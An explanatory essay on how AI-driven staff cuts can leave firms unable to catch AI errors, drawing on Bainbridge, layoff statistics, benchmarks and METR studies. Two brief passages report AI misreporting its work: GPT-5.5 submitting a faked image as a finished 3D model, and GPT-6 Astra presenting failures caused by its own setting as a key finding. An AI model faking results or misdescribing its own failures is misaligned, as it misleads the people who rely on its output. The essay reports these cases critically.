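# Loss of in-house expertise after AI-driven staff cuts, and unchecked errors in critical tasks

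## What experienced staff do in a firm, and how AI-related cuts remove them

In-house expertise is the knowledge that lets a firm's own staff do a task, judge the results and fix mistakes. Over the past few years, many firms have given part of their office work to AI systems, and some have cut staff or hired fewer people to save money. If a firm loses the people who could tell when the software is wrong, it may keep working at its old pace but no longer notice errors. Executives, economists and researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much harm it does.

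In an imaginary but ordinary insurance claims office, a handler with fifteen years' experience opens a file on a burst pipe, reads the policy, looks at the photographs and the repair invoice, and sets a payment. She also reviews settlements that others have drafted, and sends one back because the contractor charged for drying a wooden floor but the photographs show tiles. When the payment system pays a batch of claims twice, she knows which transfers the bank can still stop, which customers to call, and how to process the day's claims by hand.

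Software that drafts settlements can take over much of the work of setting payments, which is the work managers measure, in claims closed per day or cost per claim. Those figures barely reflect an experienced handler's judging of results, since a claim she corrected looks like any other closed claim. They don't reflect her ability to recover from a breakdown until something breaks. A manager can therefore conclude in good faith that the office needs four handlers instead of ten, and for months nothing may contradict the decision. Any harm would come later, as a long outage or as escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that pass review and take effect. There may be no harm, because the software may make fewer mistakes than the handlers did, and a second AI system may be able to do some of the checking. But claims closed per day is not evidence either way. Hoque, Davenport and Scade, in *AI Transformation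 Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, argue that early AI-driven layoffs often exposed gaps in organisational knowledge, and that some employers have since reversed course.

Part of what the handler knows is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. She could list the policy rules for a successor in an afternoon, but listing everything that makes an invoice look wrong would be much harder. A handover document therefore records only some of what a departing employee knows.

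The staff who remain can miss errors for two reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a reviewer approves the payment for the wooden floor while the picture on her screen shows tiles. Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or workforce that no longer practises it. The two look alike from outside because the error goes through either way, but they call for different remedies because only the reviewer with automation bias still has the knowledge to catch the error.

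How much this matters depends on the task. A task is critical if an undetected error can seriously harm people, expose data or stop an essential service. Examples include a health insurer's decision on an urgent operation and setting who can open a hospital's patient files. Few burst-pipe claims are critical in this sense.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is much older than current AI, and its classic statement is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She started with the system's designer, who sees the human operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator's role. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Broadly, these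 tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also depends on use, because people quickly recall what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average at a time when their job no longer maintains it. Written procedures cannot make up for the lost skill because they cannot cover every possibility. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

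Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She considered it a more serious problem that the firm installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable.

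She also noticed that the first people to monitor an automated plant had previously run it by hand. The systems of her day were, she wrote, "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they so rarely need a person to intervene.

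Not all of this transfers to an office. Bainbridge's operators had seconds or minutes to act, whereas a claims reviewer can usually set a file aside and return to it later. Reading a drafted settlement is also more active than watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. Nor did she measure what happened to firms that automated; she based her prediction on laboratory and plant studies. But her point about practice does not depend on speed, and her point about timing seems directly relevant to firms adopting AI now, whose reviewers mostly learned the work by doing it. Good results in the first few years are therefore weak evidence of how review will go once those people have left.

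### The routes by which expertise leaves

Firms that reduce staffing because of AI probably do so more often by hiring fewer people than by laying workers off. In August 2026 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey what they had changed because of AI in the previous six months. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 4% of the service firms that used AI had laid workers off because of it, and about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. No manufacturer reported such layoffs. But about 13% of the service firms had hired more people because of AI, and just over a third had retrained existing staff, in many cases teaching them to verify what the AI produces.

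AI-related cuts differ in how quickly a firm loses knowledge and in whether anyone decides that it should go. A layoff removes knowledge at once, but the firm chooses who leaves, so a careful manager can keep the handler who knows how to stop a payment run. Under a hiring freeze, the current experts stay, but the firm loses their knowledge years later because nobody has been learning from them. This is why the recent fall in junior hiring is a concern.

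A firm that cuts staff by not replacing people who leave does not choose whose expertise it loses. People retire or find better jobs one at a time and take their knowledge with them, without any announcement. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and has named AI among the reasons. A company with several years to reach such a target could do so largely by not filling vacancies.

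When a firm outsources work, the knowledge may survive intact at the contractor, but the firm no longer holds it. The firm may also have nobody left who can judge the contractor's work, including any part the contractor has passed to an AI system.

Reassignment is the gentlest way for a firm to lose expertise, and the easiest to overlook. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described a large company whose AI now answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits. The human resources staff who used to answer them have more time for conversations about careers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) presents this as a sensible use of experienced people. But those staff no longer handle the routine questions, and on Bainbridge's account their knowledge of the benefits rules will weaken. They still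 work for the company, so it can ask them to take a turn at the old work.

### How many cuts employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of announced US job cuts, sorted by the reason employers give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the overall totals for November 2026, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the number employers attributed to AI. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the May figure for AI, which was a record.

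| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts for which employers named AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly figures vary too much for any single month to show a trend, but the direction over the year is fairly clear. Employers named AI more than two and a half times as often as in 2025, while announcing far fewer cuts in total. The kind of employer also changed, with consumer-goods makers and insurers joining the technology companies in November. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most the firm has recorded for them in any month and slightly more than in November 2008. Allstate named AI as a factor in its own cuts. Insurance employment had already been shrinking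 for some time, whatever the causes. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports thirteen consecutive months of job losses.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. Challenger's total since 2023 is 214,218, or about 193,000 without November. The two totals are fairly close, as expected, because both rely on companies' announcements. For the same reason, Goldman's count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which account for much of the change, judging by the New York evidence.

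These numbers are small relative to the whole labour market. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites government data showing that American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, so eleven months of announced AI-related cuts come to less than a tenth of one ordinary month's layoffs. That is reassuring about employment but is little guide to lost expertise, because the counts cover jobs and not what the people in them knew. A firm can lose its ability to check its work when three experienced people leave, even if it could have managed without three hundred recent recruits.

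AI use is now common but not universal. Goldman estimates from Census Bureau survey data that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, with rates above 60% in computing and publishing. The New York survey found much higher rates, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers, and describes them as towards the high end of existing estimates. Even in that survey, only 17% of workers used AI at the median service firm that had adopted it.

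### Why the cause of a cut is hard to establish

Challenger's figures record the reasons employers give, which nobody verifies. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said of AI replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data" (Human Resources Director). Some announced cuts never happen. Others involve no departing worker, because an announcement can cover removing vacant posts or withdrawing earlier hiring plans (CME Group, 2025).

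Employers have a reason to overstate AI's role in job cuts, because a cut attributed to new technology sounds more strategic than one attributed to weak sales. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises the possibility that companies are hiding behind AI. Other companies may sincerely expect AI to replace staff but make the cuts too early. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) concludes from a survey of executives that firms are cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI might do. Of the 1,006 who answered, 39% had made low to moderate reductions on that basis and 21% had made large ones, according to the newsletter essay *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. This is worse for in-house expertise than straightforward replacement, since the experienced staff may be gone before there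 is a working system for them to test. Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April 2026 that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs is going to it. In such cases, there may be no software doing the departed workers' tasks.

It is just as plausible that employers under-report AI's role in job cuts. Many cite only "restructuring". Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) lists 128,255 cuts under that reason in the first eleven months of 2025, more than twice the number for AI. AI may have prompted some of those reorganisations, but the label doesn't show which. Since March 2025, New York State's mass-layoff notice form has included a box for "technological innovation or automation". More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to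 National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). AI may have caused none of them, but the form does not make clear whether an answer is compulsory, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. An employer in doubt has little to gain by ticking the box. From July 2027, California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

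Executives' forecasts are also a poor guide to actual cuts. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, 13% of service firms expected AI-related layoffs within six months. About the same share had expected them the year before, but very few followed through (Liberty Street Economics, 2025). A more recent poll by the consultancy Mercer deserves similar skepticism. In it, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years.

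Many job cuts may have no single cause. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that automation disrupts employment little when the economy is healthy and much more during slowdowns. Suppose an insurer has had capable software for two years and dismisses its claims handlers when premiums fall. It could truthfully give either "AI" or "economic conditions" as the reason on a form.

The stated reason for a staff cut matters less to the loss of expertise than whether an AI system now does the work and whether the firm still employs anyone who could judge that work. Announcements seldom include either fact. A claims handler dismissed in an ordinary cost-cutting round takes the same knowledge with her as one replaced by software. If the insurer buys the software a year later, nobody will have counted her departure as an AI-related cut, but the office will have the same difficulty checking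 its settlements.

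## The case for doing critical work with AI and fewer staff

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, announced he was dismissing more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Few executives have tied a cut to AI so openly. In a letter to shareholders, quoted in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026), he wrote that a much smaller team using the company's own AI tools "can do more and do it better". He told staff, in a note reprinted by NewsX, that the business was strong and its gross profit was growing, and that he had chosen one deep cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. According to Fortune (2026), he also told shareholders "I think most companies are late" and that he expected the majority to make similar changes within a year.

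AI may not fully explain the cuts at Block. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several rounds. But Dorsey's reasoning deserves an answer whatever his motives. The case for cuts like his draws on four arguments, each of which a manager can accept or reject separately.

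### Staff costs are large and certain

An insurer that cuts six claims handlers can predict next year's savings almost to the dollar, but it can only guess what it will lose, and it may lose nothing. On this view, a manager who keeps all six pays a known sum to avoid a speculative harm. Investors seem to agree, since Block's shares rose by more than 20% in early trading after the announcement. The rise reflects what investors expected and doesn't show whether the remaining staff could do the work.

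The saving is less certain once the firm counts what it spends on AI. AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as files, code or email, can be expensive with heavy use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The median comes to about $550,000 over 230 working days, enough to pay several claims handlers. An insurer drafting settlements would need far less than a research laboratory does, but its AI bill and the time its staff spend on the software still belong in the calculation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) criticises the popular claim that AI does professional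 work a hundred times more cheaply than people. That figure covers only the cost of running the model, not the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the job.

### People make mistakes too

Defenders of staff cuts often complain that critics compare AI with an employee who makes no mistakes. Experienced handlers do misread invoices, and experts in general are wrong more often than their reputation suggests. Margondai and colleagues collect several comparisons between AI and experts. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%, but models overtook the experts within about a year. In a trial on 304 published diagnostic cases, an AI system found the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. That gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary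 practice, because the cases were unusually hard and the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague. Even so, human error is the right standard of comparison for AI.

The case for doing critical work with AI and fewer staff should rest on how many errors go uncaught, but many firms would compare only how often the software and the staff are wrong. Suppose a claims office settles 50,000 claims a year. Its handlers get 4% wrong and its reviewers catch half of those, so 1,000 wrong settlements go out. The firm then buys software that gets only 3% wrong and, encouraged by this, dismisses the reviewers as well as the handlers. Now 1,500 wrong settlements go out, even though the software is more accurate than the handlers it replaced. To get back to 1,000, the remaining staff would have to catch a third of the software's errors.

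The cut may still save the insurer money. If a wrong settlement costs it $400 on average, the 500 extra errors cost $200,000 a year, probably much less than the salaries saved. That could be a reasonable trade for burst-pipe claims, but it usually isn't for a critical task, because a single missed error can cost more than the whole team's pay, and the person harmed may not be the one saving the money.

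People and software with equal error rates can also make different kinds of error. Ten handlers will make a variety of mistakes, but software that misreads one policy clause will probably misread it in every file where it matters. People also tend to notice when they don't know enough to handle a case, and ask someone. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models' stated confidence may be more accurate. An office that never recorded how often its handlers were wrong will have to reconstruct their error rate from old files before it can compare them with the software.

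### AI improves quickly, but unevenly

Dorsey also told shareholders that the capabilities of AI tools were "compounding faster every week", Payments Dive reports. If he is right, a firm that keeps expensive reviewers is paying to guard against a weakness that may soon disappear.

The Remote Labor Index offers some of the best evidence for this case. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology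 outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

A higher success rate also lowers the cost of each acceptable result. In July the leading agent could spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit and a 16.1% success rate, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, while freelancers charged roughly $600 on average. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget works out at about $360 per acceptable result. These figures assume that somebody can identify the acceptable results at no cost.

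A firm with no reviewer cannot. Of the 240 projects, about 141 would still fall short of the standard. A competent reviewer would send those back, and the firm would lose some time. Without one, the firm delivers them all, apart from any that are visibly broken. Some failures look like finished work. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the object, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model itself and inspecting its geometry. A manager who did not know the modelling software would have approved it. (Automated judges are not yet an easy way out, since they overrated the same model's work almost threefold.)

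The headline score also comes from the strongest model, which many firms will not use for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most tasks, and Opus 5.5 scored about half as much on the index. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's gain on the index large and important, but says it barely improved on Opus 5.5 in some other tests.

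Performance can vary just as much inside a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks from the company's researchers without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of that gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports even wider differences by type of work. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a manager who had seen agents do well at monitoring would have been wrong to trust them equally with the code.

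A manager cannot safely guess which tasks AI will do well from how easy people find them. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe current models as "jagged", meaning they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple.

The research group Epoch AI gave AI agents some of its own routine work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about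 the models it was testing. A reader without experience of such experiments could easily have believed it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including those two, none of the six met the standard for employees.

Forecasts of when reviewers will become unnecessary often rely on a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But nobody would run a critical task unsupervised at 50% reliability. In a simple model where the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, a system that finishes eight-hour tasks half the time reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. Under the same model, that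 limit would also double every time the 50% length did, but from a very low starting point. The title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure", so a firm that plans around a particular date is likely to be wrong by a wide margin.

AI is improving quickly, which makes keeping every expert for decades look wasteful, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss them now. If the software will be much better next year, the firm can wait, test the new version while the people who understand the work are still there, and then cut staff, at the cost of an extra year of salaries.

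### A small group can supervise more work

In its most moderate form, the case is that somebody must still check the output, but far fewer people are now needed to do it. OpenAI's researchers already work roughly this way. By October, their agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. The practice is spreading more slowly elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that just over 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

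Those hours measure activity, and the researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement. At 5.7 workdays of output a day, a researcher who did nothing but check would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be plenty when a test immediately shows whether a program runs, but it is probably too little when the checker has to reconstruct the reasoning behind a conclusion.

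IBM's experience suggests how a firm might make better use of its experts. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how IBM's internal AI agent for human resources answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person. If the agent forwards the right questions, a small team can concentrate on the 6% that need judgement. However, the 94% includes any wrong answers the agent gave, because it counts every question that no person handled. IBM also continues to recruit despite using the agent. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do.

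### The conditions under which the case holds

Epoch's partial automation of basic chart-making is an example of sound substitution. Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff had measured how often the charts were good enough. Basic charts change little from month to month, a designer can spot a bad one at a glance, and replacing it takes almost no effort.

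Of these conditions, measurement may be the easiest for firms to underestimate. A firm has to measure the error rate on its own files, because a benchmark average can hide a difference as large as the one between 79% and 25%, and this takes more files than people expect. An insurer that checks 300 randomly chosen settlements and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000 settlements without finding a mistake. The difference hardly matters for burst pipe claims, but it matters a great deal for a health insurer's decisions on urgent operations, where one wrong refusal in a thousand could be intolerable.

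A measured rate holds only while the task stays the same. New policy wording, a flood that brings in unfamiliar claims or an update to the AI model can invalidate last year's figure, and someone has to notice that the work has changed.

A mistake is easy to detect when recognising it takes much less effort than doing the task. For example, a reviewer can see within seconds that an invoice for a wooden floor does not match a photograph of tiles. But a setting that lets the wrong people open a hospital's patient files may cause no visible problem until somebody misuses it.

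A fairly high error rate can be acceptable when mistakes can be reversed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and it revised fourteen others. The mistakes wasted a little of readers' time. A bank can recall some mistaken payments if the insurer asks soon enough, but nobody can retrieve patient records once a stranger has copied them, or give back the weeks a patient lost because an operation was wrongly refused.

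Critical tasks therefore meet the conditions less often than ordinary office work does, though a firm may be able to split up a critical task and automate the parts it can check and undo. Even then, the firm needs a person or system that can tell right answers from wrong ones, to measure the error rate, notice when the task has changed and spot bad results. A firm relying on this argument has to identify that person or system before it decides whom to dismiss.

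## The case that cuts leave no one able to check the AI

The case against these cuts holds even if AI is good at office work. A firm can buy good software, dismiss the people who knew the work, and let more errors through than before, while everything appears to have improved in its own records. Critics argue that ordinary management is likely to produce this result, because a firm can see the savings at once and the lost knowledge only much later.

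### Rohde's five steps

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) sets out the argument in five steps, each leading to the next. First, AI produces plausible output that seems to replace a person's work. Second, managers infer that it has also replaced the ability behind the work. Third, they hire less, run leaner teams and depend more on outside AI suppliers. Fourth, hidden problems build up as the remaining staff spend time checking output, tacit knowledge disappears and fewer juniors learn the job. Finally, when many firms do the same, the wider economy becomes fragile: organisations recover badly from failures, young people find fewer ways into skilled work, and a few AI suppliers gain power.

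The manager of the insurance office compares a few dozen of the software's draft settlements with the handlers' own, sees no difference and leaves four vacancies unfilled. Two years later the payment system pays a batch of claims twice, and nobody in the office knows which transfers the bank can still stop.

Rohde calls the mistaken inference "capability masking" and the slower loss of skilled people "capability erosion". Neither requires bad faith. A hiring freeze improves this quarter's accounts, but five years later nobody can trace the lack of an experienced employee to it. This difference in timing is probably the most persuasive part of the argument, since it would exist however good the software was. The second step is less secure, because some managers may know they are losing expertise and decide that the saving is worth it.

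Rohde's paper is a conceptual synthesis of research on software engineering, labour markets and politics. It does not follow any firm through all five steps or estimate how many firms have taken them. It acknowledges contrary findings by Google's DORA programme and by GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, that AI helped software teams produce more or better code. Rohde replies that the benefits are most convincing where people still review the work, so the findings don't show that a firm can do without reviewers. That is fair, but the studies that found problems with AI code also don't show what happens after a firm dismisses its reviewers.

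### What METR has found since its 2025 trial

Rohde's main field evidence is a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source software projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to its code. They complained that the AI missed things that people familiar with the project knew, such as which older versions a change still had to work with.

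The finding that AI slowed developers down is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. But METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

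Newer models help more. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the two models but doesn't measure the total benefit of using either.

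The other half of the 2025 result, that skilled people misjudge how much AI helps them, has more support. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value. Seven respondents put the gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

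So Rohde's argument should no longer include the claim that AI slows experts down. Rohde can still claim that output gives a misleading impression of what AI has contributed, though the direct evidence is one small trial with old software. If the developers doing the work could be wrong about AI's contribution, a manager who sees only the results may well be wrong too. But METR measured speed and value, not errors that escaped review.

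### A model of who needs to know what

In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025, revised March 2026), Xu, Hou and colleagues ask whom a profit-seeking firm should hire if it knows that AI makes mistakes and insists on catching every one.

The firm in their model has a layer of workers and a layer of experts. Problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *x* can solve anything up to difficulty *x*, so a worker at 0.6 solves 60% of problems alone. For the rest, the worker consults an expert, who knows every answer, and then completes the task. More knowledgeable workers consult less often but earn more, and each further step in knowledge raises the wage by more than the one before. The firm chooses the *x* that minimizes its total wage bill.

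The model then adds AI. The AI's capability, *r*, determines how difficult a problem it can handle or help with, and its error rate, *h*, is the chance that an output is wrong. Someone also has to spend time checking each output, and more time correcting the wrong ones.

The effects depend on whether the firm uses AI for automation, in which the AI does a job itself, or for augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. They also depend on whether the AI takes on the workers' role or the experts'. Applied to a claims office, the four combinations look like this:

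| | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker level** | AI settles the easier claims and handlers check them. The firm needs fewer handlers, who must know more. | AI helps handlers with claims beyond their own knowledge, and experts check those claims. Handlers can know less. |
| **Expert level** | AI answers handlers' questions, and experts check the resulting work. Handlers can know less. | AI helps experts answer handlers' questions faster. Handlers can know less. |

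The top-left combination most resembles the staff cuts that worry critics. Suppose 100 claims arrive every hour, a handler needs an hour for each, and a consultation takes an expert 30 minutes. At the wages in one of the paper's illustrations, the firm does best with about 30 experts and 100 handlers who can each solve 41% of claims alone.

Now AI takes over the easiest 40 claims and gets four of them wrong. Handlers spend 60 hours on the other claims. Checking the AI's 40 settlements takes 16 hours, at 24 minutes each, and redoing the four wrong ones takes about three more. The firm therefore needs 79 handlers instead of 100.

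The firm should also hire more knowledgeable handlers. Raising their knowledge now costs less in total, because the firm pays to do so for 79 handlers instead of 100, while each extra claim that a handler can solve alone still saves an expert half an hour. The best level of knowledge therefore rises from 41% to 51%.

A more direct reason is that, in the model, people can check only work they understand, so handlers must know at least as much as the AI does. If the AI settled the easiest 80% of claims, the firm would want 58 handlers who could settle those claims themselves, and ten experts. An insurer that replaced experienced handlers with a few cheap juniors and told them to approve the software's settlements would be doing the opposite of what is best for the firm in the model.

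AI used at expert level lowers the entry requirement for handlers. If they can get answers from software, or faster ones from an expert, the firm has less reason to pay for handlers who rarely need to ask. In the basic model, AI that helps handlers with harder claims has a similar effect. But Xu and colleagues show in an appendix that this result can reverse if the AI also greatly speeds up work that handlers already understand. The firm may then want handlers who know more, because they can use that speed on more claims.

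Faster consultations can also increase the demand for experts for a while. In another of the paper's settings, a consultation takes 42 minutes and 100 handlers solve 75% of claims alone. The other 25 claims an hour keep 17 or 18 experts busy. If AI cuts the average consultation to 30 minutes, including time lost to its errors, the firm does best with cheaper handlers who solve only 54%. They bring 46 claims an hour to the experts, so the firm needs 23 experts. The number falls below its starting point only when consultations are much faster. At 12 minutes each, the firm needs about 16 experts. A manager who dismissed experts as soon as consultations became faster could therefore be cutting them when the best staffing plan required more.

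Xu and colleagues present a related pattern for all four uses of AI, in which the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises. Their equations show that the pattern is less general than it sounds. When AI speeds up consultations, the number of experts rises at first only if workers used to solve more than half of the problems alone. When AI automates workers' tasks, the number of experts does not rise. It fell from 30 to 24 in the first example, and experts became a slightly larger share of the staff only because the number of handlers fell faster.

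For a firm considering staff cuts, the model's most important assumption is that people check every AI output and never miss an error. The model can therefore measure the cost of proper checking, but not the effects of skipping it. In the first example, a firm that skipped the checks could manage with 60 handlers instead of 79, but would send out four wrong settlements an hour. The firm would see the saving in its payroll, but would find no sign of the errors in its accounts until customers complained.

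The model also assumes that a firm can see exactly what each applicant knows and hire any level of knowledge it wants, and that nobody learns on the job or forgets anything. A firm that had cut too deeply could therefore hire the right people again, which critics expect to be much harder in practice. The basic version also gives experts complete knowledge and treats the AI's error rate as unrelated to its capability, but these assumptions are less worrying because the main findings reportedly hold when each is relaxed in the appendices.

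Xu and colleagues do not test the model on firms. They argue that it fits evidence that junior employment is falling while senior employment is stable, which they take as a sign that firms are choosing automation over augmentation. Other explanations could also fit this evidence. They expect the model to work best in fields such as software, law and finance, where an output is usually either right or wrong and mistakes are expensive.

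### Counting the errors that escape

Reviewers miss some errors, and the number they miss can rise sharply when a firm cuts its experts. The figures in this example are illustrative, since measured detection rates vary widely with the task and the reviewer. An AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Experts catch 70% of the errors, so 140 go back for correction and 60 escape. If the firm then dismisses the experts and the remaining staff catch 20%, or 40 errors, 160 escape even though the software is as accurate as before.

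The general rule is:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The firm's own error log would give the opposite impression, because it listed 140 errors when the experts were there and now lists 40. A manager could report that recorded errors had fallen by 71%, even though the number reaching customers had risen to more than two and a half times its old level. Even a careful manager could therefore make the mistaken inference in Rohde's second step.

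To get back to 60 escaped errors without the experts, the firm needs better software. At an error rate of 0.75%, the AI gets 75 outputs wrong, the remaining staff catch 15 and 60 escape. Below 0.75%, the firm does better than it did with its experts and the old software. The target depends on how much the remaining staff can catch:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors that escape at a 2% error rate | AI error rate at which 60 escape |
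|---|---|---|
| 70% (the experts) | 60 | 2% |
| 50% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 160 | 0.75% |
| None | 200 | 0.6% |

The last row should encourage those who favour cuts. If the AI's error rate falls below 0.6%, the firm could stop reviewing its work and still let through fewer errors than before. But the target also depends on how good the experts were. If they had caught 95% of errors, they would have missed only ten, and the AI would need an error rate of 0.125% to match that with the same remaining staff. For critical tasks, where a firm has most reason to employ excellent reviewers, the AI may therefore need to improve much more.

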